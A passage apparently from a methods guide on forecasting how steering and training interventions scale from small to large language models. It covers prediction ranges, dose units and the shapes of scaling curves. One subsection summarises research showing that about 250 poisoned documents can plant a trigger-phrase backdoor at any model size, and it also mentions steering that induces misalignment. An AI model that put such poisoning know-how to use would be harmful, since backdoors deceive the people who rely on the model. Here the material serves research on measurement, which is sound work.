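| Broader category ("animal" for "dog") | 0.25–0.45 | 0.085–0.902 |
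| First letter | 0.05–0.20 | 0.358–0.777 |
| Capitalising a word | 0.00–0.05 | 0.030–0.865 |
| Reversing a word | 0.00–0.08 | 0.028–0.393 |

For the other six, the registered ranges were 0.45–0.60 for antonyms, 0.20–0.40 for synonyms, 0.40–0.65 for capital cities, 0.25–0.50 for translation between English and Spanish, 0.30–0.55 for the colours of objects and 0.00–0.05 for reversing the sentiment of a sentence.

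The last three tasks in the table work on the letters of a word. Nadaf used them as negative controls, expecting steering to fail or nearly fail. Accuracy on the first-letter task exceeded the predicted range in every model. Accuracy on capitalisation also exceeded its range in all four Llama and Gemma models, at 0.413 to 0.865, but stayed near zero in the two Mistral models. Nadaf reported both as failed predictions and suggested afterwards that large models may handle letters by matching patterns rather than step by step. This new explanation may be right, but it needs its own test.

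Nadaf wrote that word reversal behaved as predicted, although its highest accuracy was nearly five times the upper limit of the recorded range and well above 0.10, the level at which the study counted steering as successful. Nadaf seems to have judged the result against a looser expectation that the task would go badly, rather than against the range. A directional prediction can replace a numerical one in this way without anyone intending it.

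Past tenses and plurals did far better than expected, so these predictions missed too. The beliefs behind the range implied that at most 55% of past tenses would be correct, but at least 82% were correct in every model. Some of those beliefs must have been wrong, whether about the task, the models or the method of measurement. For example, Nadaf reported the best accuracy over all the layers and steering strengths tried, which raises the score. A forecast that did not allow for this would have been too low even if the account of the task was correct.

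Excusing overshoots also weakens the test, because if any accuracy above 0.35 is a success, 65% of the scale counts as a success instead of 20%. An overshoot can also reveal a second mechanism as clearly as a shortfall can. For instance, the modified 360M model in *Zoology* closed 93% of the overall gap, but better recall on the marked tokens could explain only 39%.

The study also tested a directional prediction, which failed just as clearly. Nadaf expected many cases where the logit lens, a method of reading intermediate activations, could recover the right answer but steering failed. Only 3 of the 72 combinations of task and model fit this pattern, while 10 showed the reverse.

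### Deriving a range from small models

A range needs a centre and a width, and both should come from data. Suppose a team applies its intervention to five small models and closes 73%, 78%, 80%, 83% and 86% of the gap. The mean is 80% and the standard deviation is 4.95 points. A 95% confidence interval for the mean runs from 74% to 86%, but that interval describes the average of many small models, and the target model is a single new case. The team needs a prediction interval, which also allows for differences between individual models:

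mean ± t × s × √(1 + 1/n)

Here s is the standard deviation, n is the number of small models, and t is a multiplier that is larger when n is small. For five models, t is 2.78, and the formula gives 80 ± 15, or 65% to 95%.

This treats the target model as one more draw from the same population as the small ones. If its score will be noisier than theirs, the range has to be wider. The small models should also differ in more than their random seeds, because five seeds of one model don't show how the effect varies with training data, task or architecture. An earlier study of function vectors, which covered three tasks on one model, found a correlation of −0.572 between how closely two vectors aligned and how well steering transferred between their prompts. Two of the three tasks barely worked. With twelve tasks and six models, Nadaf found correlations between −0.20 and +0.13. A range based on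 the variation within the original three tasks would have been much too narrow. The centre of the range may also have to move if the effect changes with model size.

Measuring the unmodified target model first can help set the prediction, and doing so does not invalidate the test. In Nadaf's study, accuracy on the broader-category task ran from 0.085 to 0.902 across six models, so no single range 0.20 wide could have covered them all. But a model's accuracy without steering or examples correlated well with its accuracy with steering (0.72 to 0.87). A separate range for each model, calculated from that baseline, would probably have done better.

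A team can sometimes calculate the range from the parts of the explanation, as the *Zoology* figures allow. If a team expects the marked tokens to account for 40% to 52% of the gap and the remedy to repair 75% to 95% of that, the whole intervention should close between 30% and 49% of the gap. This range is somewhat wide, because it multiplies the extremes and both figures are unlikely to be at their limits together. The team should still express the effect as a plain difference or a share of the gap. Witte and colleagues object to dividing an effect by the standard deviation of the data, a common practice in psychology, because the theory predicts the difference but not the spread.

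None of these calculations accounts for the possibility that the explanation does not apply to the target model. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) proved theorems about what two simplified learning models have in common after separate training runs. Preregistered tests in those simplified models confirmed the main predictions, but several of them failed in trained networks that fell outside the theorems' assumptions. More runs of the simplified models could not have revealed this. Widening the predicted range to allow for such failures would be a mistake, because the test is meant to find out whether the explanation carries over.

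### Ranges too wide to fail

The 35% result would have confirmed a predicted range of 10% to 100%. A cautious team can honestly arrive at a range this wide by assuming the worst about every source of uncertainty and adding them all up, or by running too few small models. If the team above had tested only two small models, and they had closed 76% and 84% of the gap, the multiplier t would be 12.7 and the 95% prediction interval would run from −8% to 168%. The interval would be calculated correctly, but almost no result could contradict it.

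The cheapest way to narrow the range is to train more small models. With ten models and the same standard deviation, the range shrinks from 65–95% to about 68–92%. It can't get much narrower than 70–90% however many models the team trains, because the models differ from one another.

Before recording a range, the team should check that it excludes zero, the gain expected from a meaningless change of equal strength, and the effect predicted by a rival explanation. In the invented case, the meaningless change might produce a gain of 3 points, or 15% of the gap. If the rival explanation is that the cause operates in the large model but accounts for only half as much of the behaviour there, the intervention should close about 40% of the gap, and a range that starts at 35% cannot separate the two explanations. If the small-model data do not support a narrower range, the team should record a directional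 prediction and label it as one, since a very wide range tests little more than the sign of the effect and looks more exact than it is.

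## Making the strength of an intervention comparable between models

Researchers usually set the strength of an intervention with a number in their code, such as a steering coefficient or a learning rate. The dose is that strength expressed in a unit meant to be comparable between models. Copying a setting from a small model to a large one often changes the dose. If the intervention then has little effect, the dose may be wrong rather than the explanation being tested.

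A constant in the optimiser Adam shows how this happens. Adam divides each parameter's update by the typical size of its recent gradients, which measure how steeply the loss changes with that parameter. To avoid dividing by zero, it adds a tiny constant called epsilon, normally 10⁻⁸, to the divisor. Epsilon makes almost no difference in small models, but Wortsman and colleagues found that gradients shrink as models and learning rates grow, so the same epsilon reduces the updates more. In a 4.8B model trained at a learning rate of 0.3, the gradients were about as small as epsilon, and lowering epsilon to 10⁻¹⁵ improved the loss.

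### Relative strength in activation steering

In activation steering, the effect depends on how long the added vector is compared with the activations it joins. (A vector's length is the square root of the sum of its squared entries.) *How Far Can You Steer?* therefore defines a relative strength:

relative strength = |coefficient| × length of steering vector / typical activation length

The typical length is an average over unsteered activations at the same layer.

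Suppose activations in a small model have a typical length of 20 and the steering vector has a length of 4. A coefficient of 1.5 adds a vector of length 6, so the relative strength is 6/20 = 0.30. In the target model, activations have a typical length of 120 and the steering vector has a length of 10. The same relative strength requires a coefficient of

0.30 × 120 / 10 = 3.6

Copying the coefficient of 1.5 would give a relative strength of only 15/120 = 0.125. If the effect is proportional to the dose, an intervention that closed 80% of a gap in the small model would then close only 33% in the target model. A correct explanation could therefore produce almost the same result as the 35% in the invented case.

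Activation lengths can differ a lot even within one model. In *Look Before You Steer*, Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) report lengths of about 75 at layer 22 of a 2B model and about 188 at layer 24. The model's output broke down when they steered at layer 24, and they attribute this to the fixed set of coefficients applying 2.5 times as much force there. That would make sense if their code multiplied each coefficient by the activation length, but then the strength relative to the activations would have been the same at both layers. Their written formula doesn't include this multiplication, and without it the added vector was weaker relative to the activations at layer 24. Reporting the added vector's length would have removed the ambiguity.

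Equal relative strength does not guarantee an equal effect, because it does not account for the vector's direction or how later layers respond. At a fixed relative strength of 0.20, *How Far Can You Steer?* found that steering one behaviour shifted others at least twice as much at one depth as at any other tested. When the explanation includes a mediator, researchers can do better by choosing each model's coefficient so that the mediator moves by the same amount in both, before they look at the behaviour.

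### Learning rates and maximal update parametrization

The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the parameters. In *Tensor Programs V*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2022) trained simple image classifiers with hidden layers of 256 to 8,192 units. The best learning rate changed by about a factor of ten over this range of widths.

Their simplest example is a network that multiplies its input x by n numbers U₁ to Uₙ, then adds up the results with weights V₁ to Vₙ. One training step changes each Vᵢ by an amount proportional to Uᵢ, say θUᵢ. The output therefore changes by

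θx(U₁² + U₂² + … + Uₙ²)

plus some smaller terms. Every term in the brackets is positive, so the sum grows in proportion to n. A network 32 times as wide gets about 32 times the change in output from the same learning rate.

Maximal update parametrization, or µP, scales each type of layer differently so that one training step changes the activations by about the same amount at any width. With Adam, the learning rate of the hidden and output layers is inversely proportional to width, while that of the word embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens at the input, stays the same. When width grows from 256 to 8,192, a hidden layer's learning rate falls from 0.01 to about 0.0003. Dividing the embeddings' learning rate by 32 as well would mean they hardly learn, because at a given learning rate they change by the same amount per step at any width. µP also starts the output layer with smaller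 values and scales down the attention logits.

Yang and colleagues tested this by tuning a translation model with 4 million parameters and copying the settings to a version with 40 million. Training diverged under the standard parametrization. Under µP, the larger model's median translation score was 35.33, compared with 35.00 when they spent the same compute tuning it directly. When they copied settings from a model with 13 million parameters to BERT-large, a language model with 350 million, training again diverged under the standard parametrization, while µP gave a lower loss than the published settings. A team that saw only the diverging runs could have concluded that settings found in small models are useless in large ones.

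µP has a theoretical justification only for changes in width. Yang and colleagues also found that learning rates carried over fairly well to deeper networks, larger batches and longer training, but this was an empirical result with exceptions. Settings that mainly prevent overfitting, such as weight decay, did not transfer well. Weight decay shrinks every parameter slightly at each step.

Two more recent papers partly disagree about how learning rate transfer depends on weight decay. *Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer* (2025) reports that some of µP's assumptions fail in practice, and that learning rates transfer well over longer training only when the amount of weight decay does not depend on the learning rate. *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate* (2026) reports that some parametrizations transferred reliably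 without weight decay, and that weight decay could not fix an unstable one. Transfer also became less reliable in the compute-optimal setting, where training data grows with the model. A team that plans to rely on µP should therefore check that the best learning rate stays the same across two or three small sizes under its own training recipe.

### Reproducing a large model's failure in a small one

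The conversion also works from large models to small ones. When Yang and colleagues' Transformers of width 8,192 diverged partway through training, they converted one set of failing settings to a model of width 256, which also diverged. In the small model they could quickly trace the failure to attention logits that had grown out of control, and they later confirmed the same cause in the large one. In another project, a 6B language model kept failing during training. A 100M model with the converted settings failed in the same way, and retuning the small model solved the problem.

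Researchers can use a small model to check a unit of dose. If the conversion is right, the small model should behave like the large model at the equivalent dose, including in ways it never does at the original setting. Researchers can run this check before intervening on the target model if they already have a record of how the large model responds to some other change in the same setting.

### Learning rate as a dose in the small-scale proxies study

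Wortsman and colleagues, whose prediction of a divergence appeared in the first section, measured how models of different sizes respond to the learning rate. They trained each size at seven learning rates from 0.0003 to 0.3 and plotted the final loss against the rate. The larger the model, the lower the learning rate at which training began to fail.

They repeated the runs with query-key normalisation, which rescales the query and key vectors before attention computes its logits from them. Models then trained successfully over a much wider range of learning rates, and a 1.2B model reached a low loss even at a learning rate of 0.3. At low learning rates, the curves with and without normalisation were indistinguishable, which matches the second section's prediction of no change.

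To summarise each curve, they defined the learning rate sensitivity:

sensitivity = E[min(ℓ(η), ℓ₀) − ℓ*]

Here ℓ(η) is the final loss at learning rate η, ℓ₀ is the loss before training, ℓ* is the lowest final loss at any of the rates, and E is the average over the rates. The minimum stops a diverging run from counting as worse than an untrained model. Suppose the losses at the five lowest rates are 3.20, 3.10, 3.00, 3.05 and 3.15, the runs at the two highest rates diverge, and the untrained loss is 10.4. The sensitivity is then 15.3/7 = 2.2. If normalisation leaves the first five losses unchanged and lowers the last two to 3.20 and 3.40, the sensitivity falls to 1.1/7 = 0.16. In the real experiments, normalisation greatly reduced the sensitivity, but it still rose with model size.

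The measure is meaningless if the intervention changes what the learning rate does. Wortsman and colleagues did not calculate it for a method that multiplies the learning rate by the current size of the parameters, because a learning rate of 0.01 then produces an update of a different size. For normalisation, the curves with and without the intervention overlapped at low learning rates, which they took as evidence that it had not changed what the learning rate does. The same comparison is possible for many other interventions.

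To make the prediction, they recorded the largest attention logit in the first layer after 2,000 of 100,000 training steps. Earlier values were of little use, and later on the unstable runs had long since diverged. For each learning rate, they fitted a quadratic curve to the growth of this logit with model size. From the curve for a learning rate of 0.01, they predicted that the logit in a 4.8B model without normalisation would exceed 10,000 and that the model would diverge. The model did diverge, and its logit was close to the fitted value.

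The match between the predicted and observed logit is stronger evidence for the explanation than the divergence is. Larger models were already failing at lower learning rates, so someone could have predicted the divergence from that trend without knowing anything about logits. But Wortsman and colleagues did not specify how close the logit had to be to the prediction, and they tested the prediction on one model.

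They also set the mediator directly, by forcing the largest logit to various values in a model with 10 million parameters. The loss got worse at around 1,000, and by 10,000 it was higher than that of a model that predicts the next token from the current one alone. The largest logit that ruins the 10M model is therefore about the same size as those seen when much larger models failed, so the logit is a better unit of dose here than the learning rate.

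µP kept the best learning rate stable as models grew, but it did not lower the loss or reduce the sensitivity. It also did not remove the need for query-key normalisation at high learning rates. Yang and colleagues had found lower losses as well as a stable best rate, so that benefit probably depends on the rest of the training set-up. For converting doses, the stable best rate is what matters.

### The number of examples or their share of the data

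When an intervention adds examples to the training data, the dose could be measured as the number of examples or as their share of the total. Large models usually train on more data, so matching a small model's dose by number means adding far fewer examples than matching it by share.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that the number of poisoned documents needed to plant a backdoor stayed about the same across model sizes. The backdoor was meant to make the model produce gibberish only when the prompt contained a certain trigger phrase. They trained models of 600M, 2B, 7B and 13B parameters on about 20 tokens per parameter, with three seeds for each condition. At every size, 250 poisoned documents were enough and 100 were not. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest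 model and 0.00016% for the largest. Giving the 600M and 2B models half or double the usual amount of clean data made little difference.

Matching the share would have produced a misleading failure in the smallest model, where 0.00016% of the data is about 12 documents, far fewer than the 100 that had no effect. Matching the smallest model's share instead would have put about 5,400 documents into the 13B model's data, more than 20 times as many as it needed.

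The number of examples isn't always the right unit, though. *Composite Backdoor Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2023) planted a different backdoor by fine-tuning, which is further training of an already trained model. On the same dataset, altering 3% of the examples was enough for a 7B model, while 13B and 30B models needed at least 5% and 10%, so both the number and the share had to rise with model size. Souly and colleagues also found an exception when they continued training a 6.9B model. When each batch contained more altered examples, the model needed more of them in total. They suspect that the effect depends on the number of training steps that include such examples.

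To find the right unit for measuring the strength of a new intervention, researchers can train small models on different amounts of ordinary data, adding a fixed number of examples in one set of runs and a fixed share in another. The unit that gives the same effect across amounts of data is the better candidate, but researchers also need to vary the size of the model, since the effect might still change with model size.

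### Predicting the shape of a dose curve

A dose curve plots the effect against the dose within one model, and an explanation often implies its shape. The curve has a threshold if the mediator has to pass some level before the effect appears, as with attention logits and divergence. The effect rises steadily if each extra unit of dose repairs as much as the last. It saturates if the mechanism accounts for only part of the gap, because nothing is left to repair once that part is closed. It rises and then falls if larger doses also do damage, as the bracket training in the first section did beyond a certain number of steps.

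The shape of the dose curve also depends on what is measured. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) derived dose curves for steering in a simplified model and checked them on eleven language models. The probability of most individual words related to the steered concept rises to a peak and then falls, because a few words come to dominate. The probability of the concept as a whole follows an S-curve. The model's loss on ordinary text grows with the square of the dose near zero, so doubling a small dose roughly quadruples the increase in loss. At very large doses the loss levels off, because the output no longer depends on the prompt. The loss curves consistently matched the theory, but the S-curve had some exceptions where models began printing punctuation.

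Some thresholds come from the measure rather than the model. Taimeskhanov and colleagues point out that a concept can become much more probable while its words are still too rare to appear in sampled answers. A count of the answers that mention the concept then stays flat before rising suddenly, although the probability has been rising all along.

A fall in the measured effect at high strengths is just as easy to misread. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) reports that the expression of most personality traits rises and then falls as the steering coefficient increases, while coherence falls throughout. In *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026), answers counted only if they were both harmful and coherent. At strength 1, all 313 answers from a 27B model were coherent, but only one counted. At strength 5, only four were coherent, so the count could not exceed four however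 much the steering changed the model's tendency to cause harm. Khan and colleagues detected refusals by searching for set phrases. At their highest strength, this method agreed with an independent judge only half the time, partly because broken, repetitive output contains no such phrases. A prediction of a rise and fall should therefore include a measure of coherence, to help explain the fall.

### How many doses are enough

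The invented curves below show the share of a gap closed at different relative strengths.

| Relative strength | Steady rise | Threshold | Saturation | Rise then fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.1 | 20% | 1% | 36% | 35% |
| 0.2 | 40% | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| 0.4 | 80% | 80% | 40% | 5% |

A team that tests only 0 and 0.2 gets 40% in every case. Adding 0.1 separates the steady rise and the threshold from the other two, but the saturation and rise-then-fall curves still look alike until the team tests 0.4. For these curves, 0.1 and 0.4 would be enough even without 0.2, but a team can't choose those doses in advance because it doesn't know where the curves bend. Five to seven non-zero doses, each about double the last, are therefore a safer choice in small models. If noise gives each result a standard error of 3 percentage points, the team can distinguish a fall from a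 plateau only when two neighbouring results differ by more than about 8 percentage points.

The spacing between tested coefficients limits how precisely a team can locate a threshold. Khan and colleagues looked for the smallest coefficient that raised the refusal rate by 10 points, using eight non-zero values from 0.25 to 20. In one condition, 88 of 100 steering directions produced that increase, 87 of them at 2, 3 or 5. A result of 5 means only that the threshold is above 3 and no higher than 5. At a deep layer of a 9B model, 46 of 100 directions never produced the increase. Since a strong push in the opposite direction did change refusal rates, Khan and colleagues concluded that the range of coefficients had been too small, rather than that those directions had no effect.

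A steering team can test many doses on the target model with little compute, but a team that intervenes through training needs a new training run for each dose. The training team should map the curve in small models and use its few large runs on the doses where the possible curves differ most, such as 0.1 and 0.4 in the table.

### Fixing the dose before the results

Trying many doses and reporting the best one inflates the reported effect. Suppose an intervention does nothing at any of nine doses, and each measurement has an independent standard error of 3 points. The best of the nine will still show a gain of 4.5 points on average, and there is a 20% chance that at least one will be significantly above zero, compared with 2.5% for a single dose.

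Choosing the dose on one set of questions and measuring the effect on another removes this inflation. But the dose is still not a prediction, because the team chose it using the target model's own results. If a team expects an 80% effect at a relative strength of 0.3, finding 80% at 0.9 contradicts that prediction even if the result holds up on new questions. If a team's explanation implies only how large the peak effect should be, the team can legitimately search for the best dose on separate data, provided it states beforehand that it will do so and predicts the size of the peak effect.

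Testing doses above and below the main one helps to explain an effect that is smaller than predicted. When dose is plotted on a logarithmic scale, an error in converting the dose between models shifts the whole curve sideways, while a weaker mechanism lowers it. If the effect levels off at 35% in the target model but at 80% in the small models, a larger dose will not close the gap. But if the effect rises in proportion to the dose across the tested range, half the expected effect could mean either that the dose was half what was intended or that the model responded half as strongly, and the curve alone can't show which.

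The team should record the conversion rule, the main dose and the neighbouring doses, such as half and double, before it intervenes on the target model. The main dose tests the prediction, and the others help diagnose a failed prediction. If the main dose closes 35% of the gap and the team keeps raising it until it closes 80%, the team has found a dose that works, but the original prediction has still failed.

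## Predicting how the effect changes with model size

Researchers who report that a result "transfers" to larger models may mean that, as models grow, the effect stays the same, shrinks, grows, or appears only above a certain size. A size curve plots the effect, at a comparable dose, against model size or training compute. Researchers have to state which curve they expect, because each predicts a different result in the target model.

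### Compute-equivalent gain

If an intervention makes training more efficient, researchers can express its effect as the compute it saves. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) uses a measure called the compute-equivalent gain. If ordinary training reaches a certain loss with compute C, and training with the intervention reaches the same loss with compute C/f(C), the gain is f(C). With a gain of 1.4, the modified model needs 1/1.4, or about 71%, of the compute. Earlier work treated the gain as a single number, but Gundlach and colleagues let it vary with C.

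Loss usually falls along a power law as compute grows. Chen, Vegesna and colleagues (2026), in *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents*, write it as

L(C) = E + A × (C/C₀)^(−γ)

Here E is a floor that more compute cannot lower, A is the loss above that floor at a reference compute C₀, and the exponent γ sets how quickly the loss above the floor shrinks as compute grows. The table uses an invented model family with E = 1.8, A = 0.9, C₀ = 10²⁰ operations and γ = 0.1. It gives the family's loss without the intervention, then the gain from the intervention under four possible size curves.

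| Compute | Loss | Constant | Shrinking | Growing | Only above a threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁰ | 2.70 | 1.40 | 1.40 | 1.40 | 1.00 |
| 10²¹ | 2.51 | 1.40 | 1.29 | 1.68 | 1.00 |
| 10²² | 2.37 | 1.40 | 1.19 | 2.02 | 1.40 |
| 10²³ | 2.25 | 1.40 | 1.10 | 2.42 | 1.40 |

An intervention with a constant compute gain saves the same share of compute at every model size, but it lowers the loss by less as models grow. With a gain of 1.4, the modified model's loss is 0.030 lower than the unmodified model's at 10²⁰ operations and only 0.015 lower at 10²³. A team that predicted "0.03 lower loss at any size" would overestimate the reduction at 10²³ operations by a factor of two.

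The gain stays constant when both training methods have the same floor and exponent. In the shrinking column, the modified method's exponent is 0.097 instead of 0.100, and in the growing column it is 0.109. Experiments on small models can easily miss these differences. At 10²¹ operations, the losses under a constant and a shrinking gain differ by about 0.006, which is less than the seed-to-seed standard deviation of 0.008 reported in the first section for a 300-million-parameter model.

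Gundlach and colleagues found both constant and growing gains. They changed individual components of a small Transformer, such as the activation function or the optimiser, and most changes gave a gain of less than 2. A modern Transformer and one with four older components had nearly the same exponent, so the gain from those components appears to be constant. The gain from replacing an LSTM, an older architecture that reads text one token at a time, with a Transformer grew from 7.9 at a loss target of 3.4 to 29 at a target of 2.5. The models had at most 29 million parameters, so the researchers' estimate of a gain of about 77 at 2017 compute levels is an extrapolation.

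They also found that the changes together gave a gain of only 7.9, while the product of their individual gains was 21.7. An intervention that does well in a small model without other improvements may therefore achieve less in a target model that already has them, and the difference would look like an effect of model size. Researchers can avoid this problem by giving the small models the same training recipe as the target model.

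Chen and colleagues report that adding layers to a model partway through training gives a gain that grows with compute. The gain was 1.55 at 10²⁰ operations and 1.8 at 1.2 × 10²¹, and they project 2.7 at 10²⁵. To check the modified method's loss curve, they trained a 7.4B model with eight times the largest compute used to fit the curve, and its loss matched the prediction. That is good evidence for a modest extrapolation. The projection to 10²⁵ extends more than 8,000 times beyond 1.2 × 10²¹, and it also requires the standard Transformer's curve to hold. A straight line on logarithmic axes through the first two gains, which are rounded, would reach about 3.1 instead of 2.7.

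The gain also depends on the baseline. The same 7.4B model matched the 13B version of GPT-3 on a set of benchmarks with about 20 times less compute, but that figure includes many other improvements made since GPT-3 came out in 2020. The gain of 1.8 is a fairer measure because it compares the model with a standard Transformer trained with a recipe fitted to it. But it also includes the effect of rescaling activations between blocks and adding back the output of an earlier block. Those steps alone gave a gain of 1.25 at 10²⁰ operations, so the added layers account for only part of the 1.55 measured there.

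### A shrinking gain from new optimisers

AdamW has long been the standard optimiser for language models. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2026) compared it with ten alternatives on models with 130M, 300M, 520M and 1.2B parameters. They trained the models on one, two, four or eight times the compute-optimal amount of data, which is about 20 tokens per parameter. They measured each alternative's gain by how many fewer tokens than AdamW it needed to reach the same loss.

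The fastest alternatives to AdamW, including Muon and Soap, multiply gradients by matrices instead of scaling each entry separately. Their speedup over AdamW fell from 1.4x in the smallest models to 1.1x in models with 1.2B parameters.

Suppose a team had measured a gain of 1.4 in the smallest models and predicted that, at 1.2B, matrix-based optimisers would beat AdamW (the directional prediction) and the gain would be between 1.3 and 1.5 (the constant-gain prediction). If the result were 1.1, the directional prediction would pass and the constant-gain prediction would fail. A gain of 1.4 saves 29% of the tokens and a gain of 1.1 saves 9%, so the optimisers would deliver about a third of the predicted saving. Reporting only that they "still outperform AdamW at 1.2B" would repeat the omission the researchers made in the first section's invented case.

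Even the 9% may be an overestimate, because matrix-based optimisers do extra calculation at every step. Wen and colleagues cite earlier work that kept this extra calculation below 10%. If it is close to that limit, a 1.1-fold gain in tokens saves almost no computing time.

Poor baselines explain much of the difference between these results and earlier claims. Several papers had reported that new optimisers were twice as fast as AdamW. Wen and colleagues took an AdamW recipe that many of those papers had used for a 100M model and changed only its learning rate. Training became up to twice as fast, so an optimiser could appear twice as fast as AdamW without being any better than a properly tuned AdamW. Using the same settings for every optimiser does not solve this, because the best weight decay was about 0.6 for the Lion optimiser and about 0.1 for AdamW.

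A poor baseline can also distort how the effect appears to change with model size. Suppose an optimiser has a true gain of 1.2 over AdamW at every size, but the team tunes AdamW so badly in its small models that the baseline wastes half of its compute. The measured gain there is then 2.4. If the team tunes AdamW well in the target model, the measured gain falls to 1.2 only because the tuning improved.

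Tuning may account for part of the fall that Wen and colleagues measured. Chen and colleagues cite two other studies in which Muon kept a gain of about 1.4 across model sizes when researchers scaled its settings correctly. Wen and colleagues tuned each optimiser thoroughly in models of up to 520M parameters but extrapolated the settings for 1.2B. If the extrapolated settings suited AdamW better than Muon, they would have made Muon's gain look smaller. The amount of data could matter too. The gain of 1.1 comes from models trained on eight times the compute-optimal amount of data, where Soap and another optimiser, Kron, overtook Muon. One of the two studies that found a steady gain covered only the compute-optimal amount.

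So it is unclear whether Muon's gain really shrinks with model size. A prediction about it needs to specify the model size, the number of tokens per parameter and the tuning procedure. It should also apply to the end of training, because Wen and colleagues found that the loss curves of different optimisers can cross several times as the learning rate falls.

The shape of the curve matters even more for a target beyond 1.2B. Wen and colleagues describe the gain as inversely proportional to model size, but they can't mean this literally, since a gain of 1.4 at 130M would then fall to about 0.15 at 1.2B. Several other curves pass through 1.4 at 130M and 1.1 at 1.2B. If the gain follows a power law, it drops to 0.91 at 7B, and the new optimiser becomes slower than AdamW. If only the part of the gain above 1 follows a power law, the gain at 7B is 1.03. If the gain has levelled off, it is still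 1.1. A prediction that the gain will "shrink with scale" would allow both 0.91 and 1.03, although only 1.03 would be a reason to adopt the optimiser.

### Predicting gains from models that already exist

Measuring how a training method's effect changes with model size requires many training runs. For interventions on finished models, researchers can use models that others have already trained. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, used this approach to predict the gains from two ways of improving a model's answers. In chain-of-thought prompting, the model writes out its reasoning before it answers. In self-consistency, the model answers the same question several times, and the most common answer is used as the final one.

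A single model family usually has only three to five sizes, too few to fit a reliable curve. Models from different families don't fit on one curve against compute, because some developers get more capability from the same compute than others. Ruan and colleagues therefore replaced compute with a measure of capability calculated from standard benchmarks. Across 77 models from 21 families, one combined score explained nearly 80% of the variation in benchmark results, and three scores together explained about 97%. Within each family, the main score rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of compute.

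They then related capability to performance on a new task through an S-shaped curve. With a single capability score S and a probability p of answering correctly, the relationship is

log(p/(1 − p)) = α + βS

where α and β come from fitting the curve to data. A team can fit one curve to scores without an intervention and another to scores with it. The difference between them is the size curve, with capability in place of size. In this invented example, α is −3 for both curves, while β is 1 without the intervention and 1.5 with it.

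| Capability score | Accuracy without | Accuracy with | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 5% | 0 |
| 1 | 12% | 18% | 6 |
| 2 | 27% | 50% | 23 |
| 3 | 50% | 82% | 32 |
| 4 | 73% | 95% | 22 |
| 5 | 88% | 99% | 11 |

The gain rises and then falls, although the intervention's relation to capability stays the same. It falls because strong models have few wrong answers left to correct. If the small models lie between 1 and 3 and the target model lies at 5, a team that extends the rising trend will predict far too large a gain. The team would then see the fall from 32 points to 11 as a failure of its explanation, even though the fitted curves implied that fall.

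Ruan and colleagues report that laws fitted to models weaker than Llama 2 7B reliably predicted the gains from chain-of-thought and self-consistency in stronger ones. They tested this on existing models left out of the fit. This is weaker evidence than a correct forecast about models that do not exist yet, because researchers can see results from existing models while developing a method. They also registered their fitted laws and committed to reporting the laws' accuracy on future models.

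Public models differ in their data and design as well as their capability, so a trend across them may have a cause other than capability.

### Effects that appear only above some size

Some thresholds come from the measure, as with dose curves. Marin, a project that develops language models in public, found that the benchmark scores of its Delphi models stay near chance below about 10²¹ operations, while the probabilities the models assign to answers improve smoothly. Marin therefore predicts the probabilities from compute, then converts them into benchmark scores with an S-shaped curve fitted to other developers' models. Researchers who predict that an intervention's effect will appear above a certain size should likewise specify whether they mean its effect on the probabilities or on the scores.

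Other thresholds are real because the problem the intervention solves does not arise below them. In *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B*, Dial (2026) describes how the Marin team, preparing for its largest model, tried training without a penalty on large output logits. The loss blew up in models trained on far more data than the compute-optimal amount. Dial attributes this to one component of the model that kept growing and enlarged the logits. A team that tested the penalty only in short runs might have concluded it was useless. The threshold depends on training data per parameter, so it might not appear on a curve plotted against model size alone.

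If all the small models are below the threshold, the intervention has no effect on them, and their results can't be used to locate the threshold. The mediator may still grow steadily in those models, as the attention logits did before the 4.8B divergence in the previous section. Researchers can then extrapolate that growth to find the model size at which the mediator reaches the level where the problem starts, and predict that the intervention will begin to help at that size.

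### Equal rankings and unequal effects

Researchers also usually test changes to training data on small models first. Khaddaj, Engstrom and Madry (2025), in *Small-to-Large Generalization*, found that the predictions of small and large language models generally correlate highly across different choices of training data. They also note that a change in the data does not affect small and large models identically.

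Effects in a small model can correlate highly with effects in a large model even when the large model's effects are much smaller. Suppose five changes to the data raise a small model's score by 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 points, and a large model's by 0.3, 0.6, 0.9, 1.2 and 1.5 points. The correlation is 1, and a team using the small model to choose the best dataset for the large one would choose correctly. But every effect is 70% smaller in the large model, so a prediction of equal effects would be wrong all five times.

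In *Predictable Scaling*, Zhong (2026) forecast how full-size recommendation models would perform after various proposed changes. Using a small model's result as the forecast gave an error no larger than the variation between repeated runs. A more elaborate method, which also estimated its own uncertainty, reduced the error by about another 15%. The forecasts correctly ranked the changes worth acting on and used 79% to 88% less compute than full-size tests. This accuracy is good enough for choosing between changes with large effects, but if an effect is smaller than the variation between runs, the forecast may get its sign wrong.

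### Forecasting a whole run and forecasting an effect

Marin publishes forecasts of the final loss before its large training runs. For the largest Delphi model, which has 25 billion parameters and was trained on 600 billion tokens, the forecast was within 0.2% of the actual loss. Marin based this forecast on smaller models, using 300 times less compute than the full run.

Marin then forecast the loss of a mixture-of-experts model, a design that uses only some of its parameters for each token, in this case 16B of 129B. *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run* (Liang, 2026) gives the registered loss as 2.252. *Marin 535B-A23B launch note* (Hall, 2026) reports that the run came within 1% of this, so the final loss was between about 2.23 and 2.27. Dial reports that a second mixture-of-experts model, with 67B parameters and ten times as much training data, also came within 1% of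 its target.

These forecasts are impressive, but they predict the loss of one run, while the effect of an intervention is a small difference between two runs. The invented model family from the start of this section has a loss of 2.25 at 10²³ operations, close to the registered figure. At that compute, different gains would lower the loss by the following amounts.

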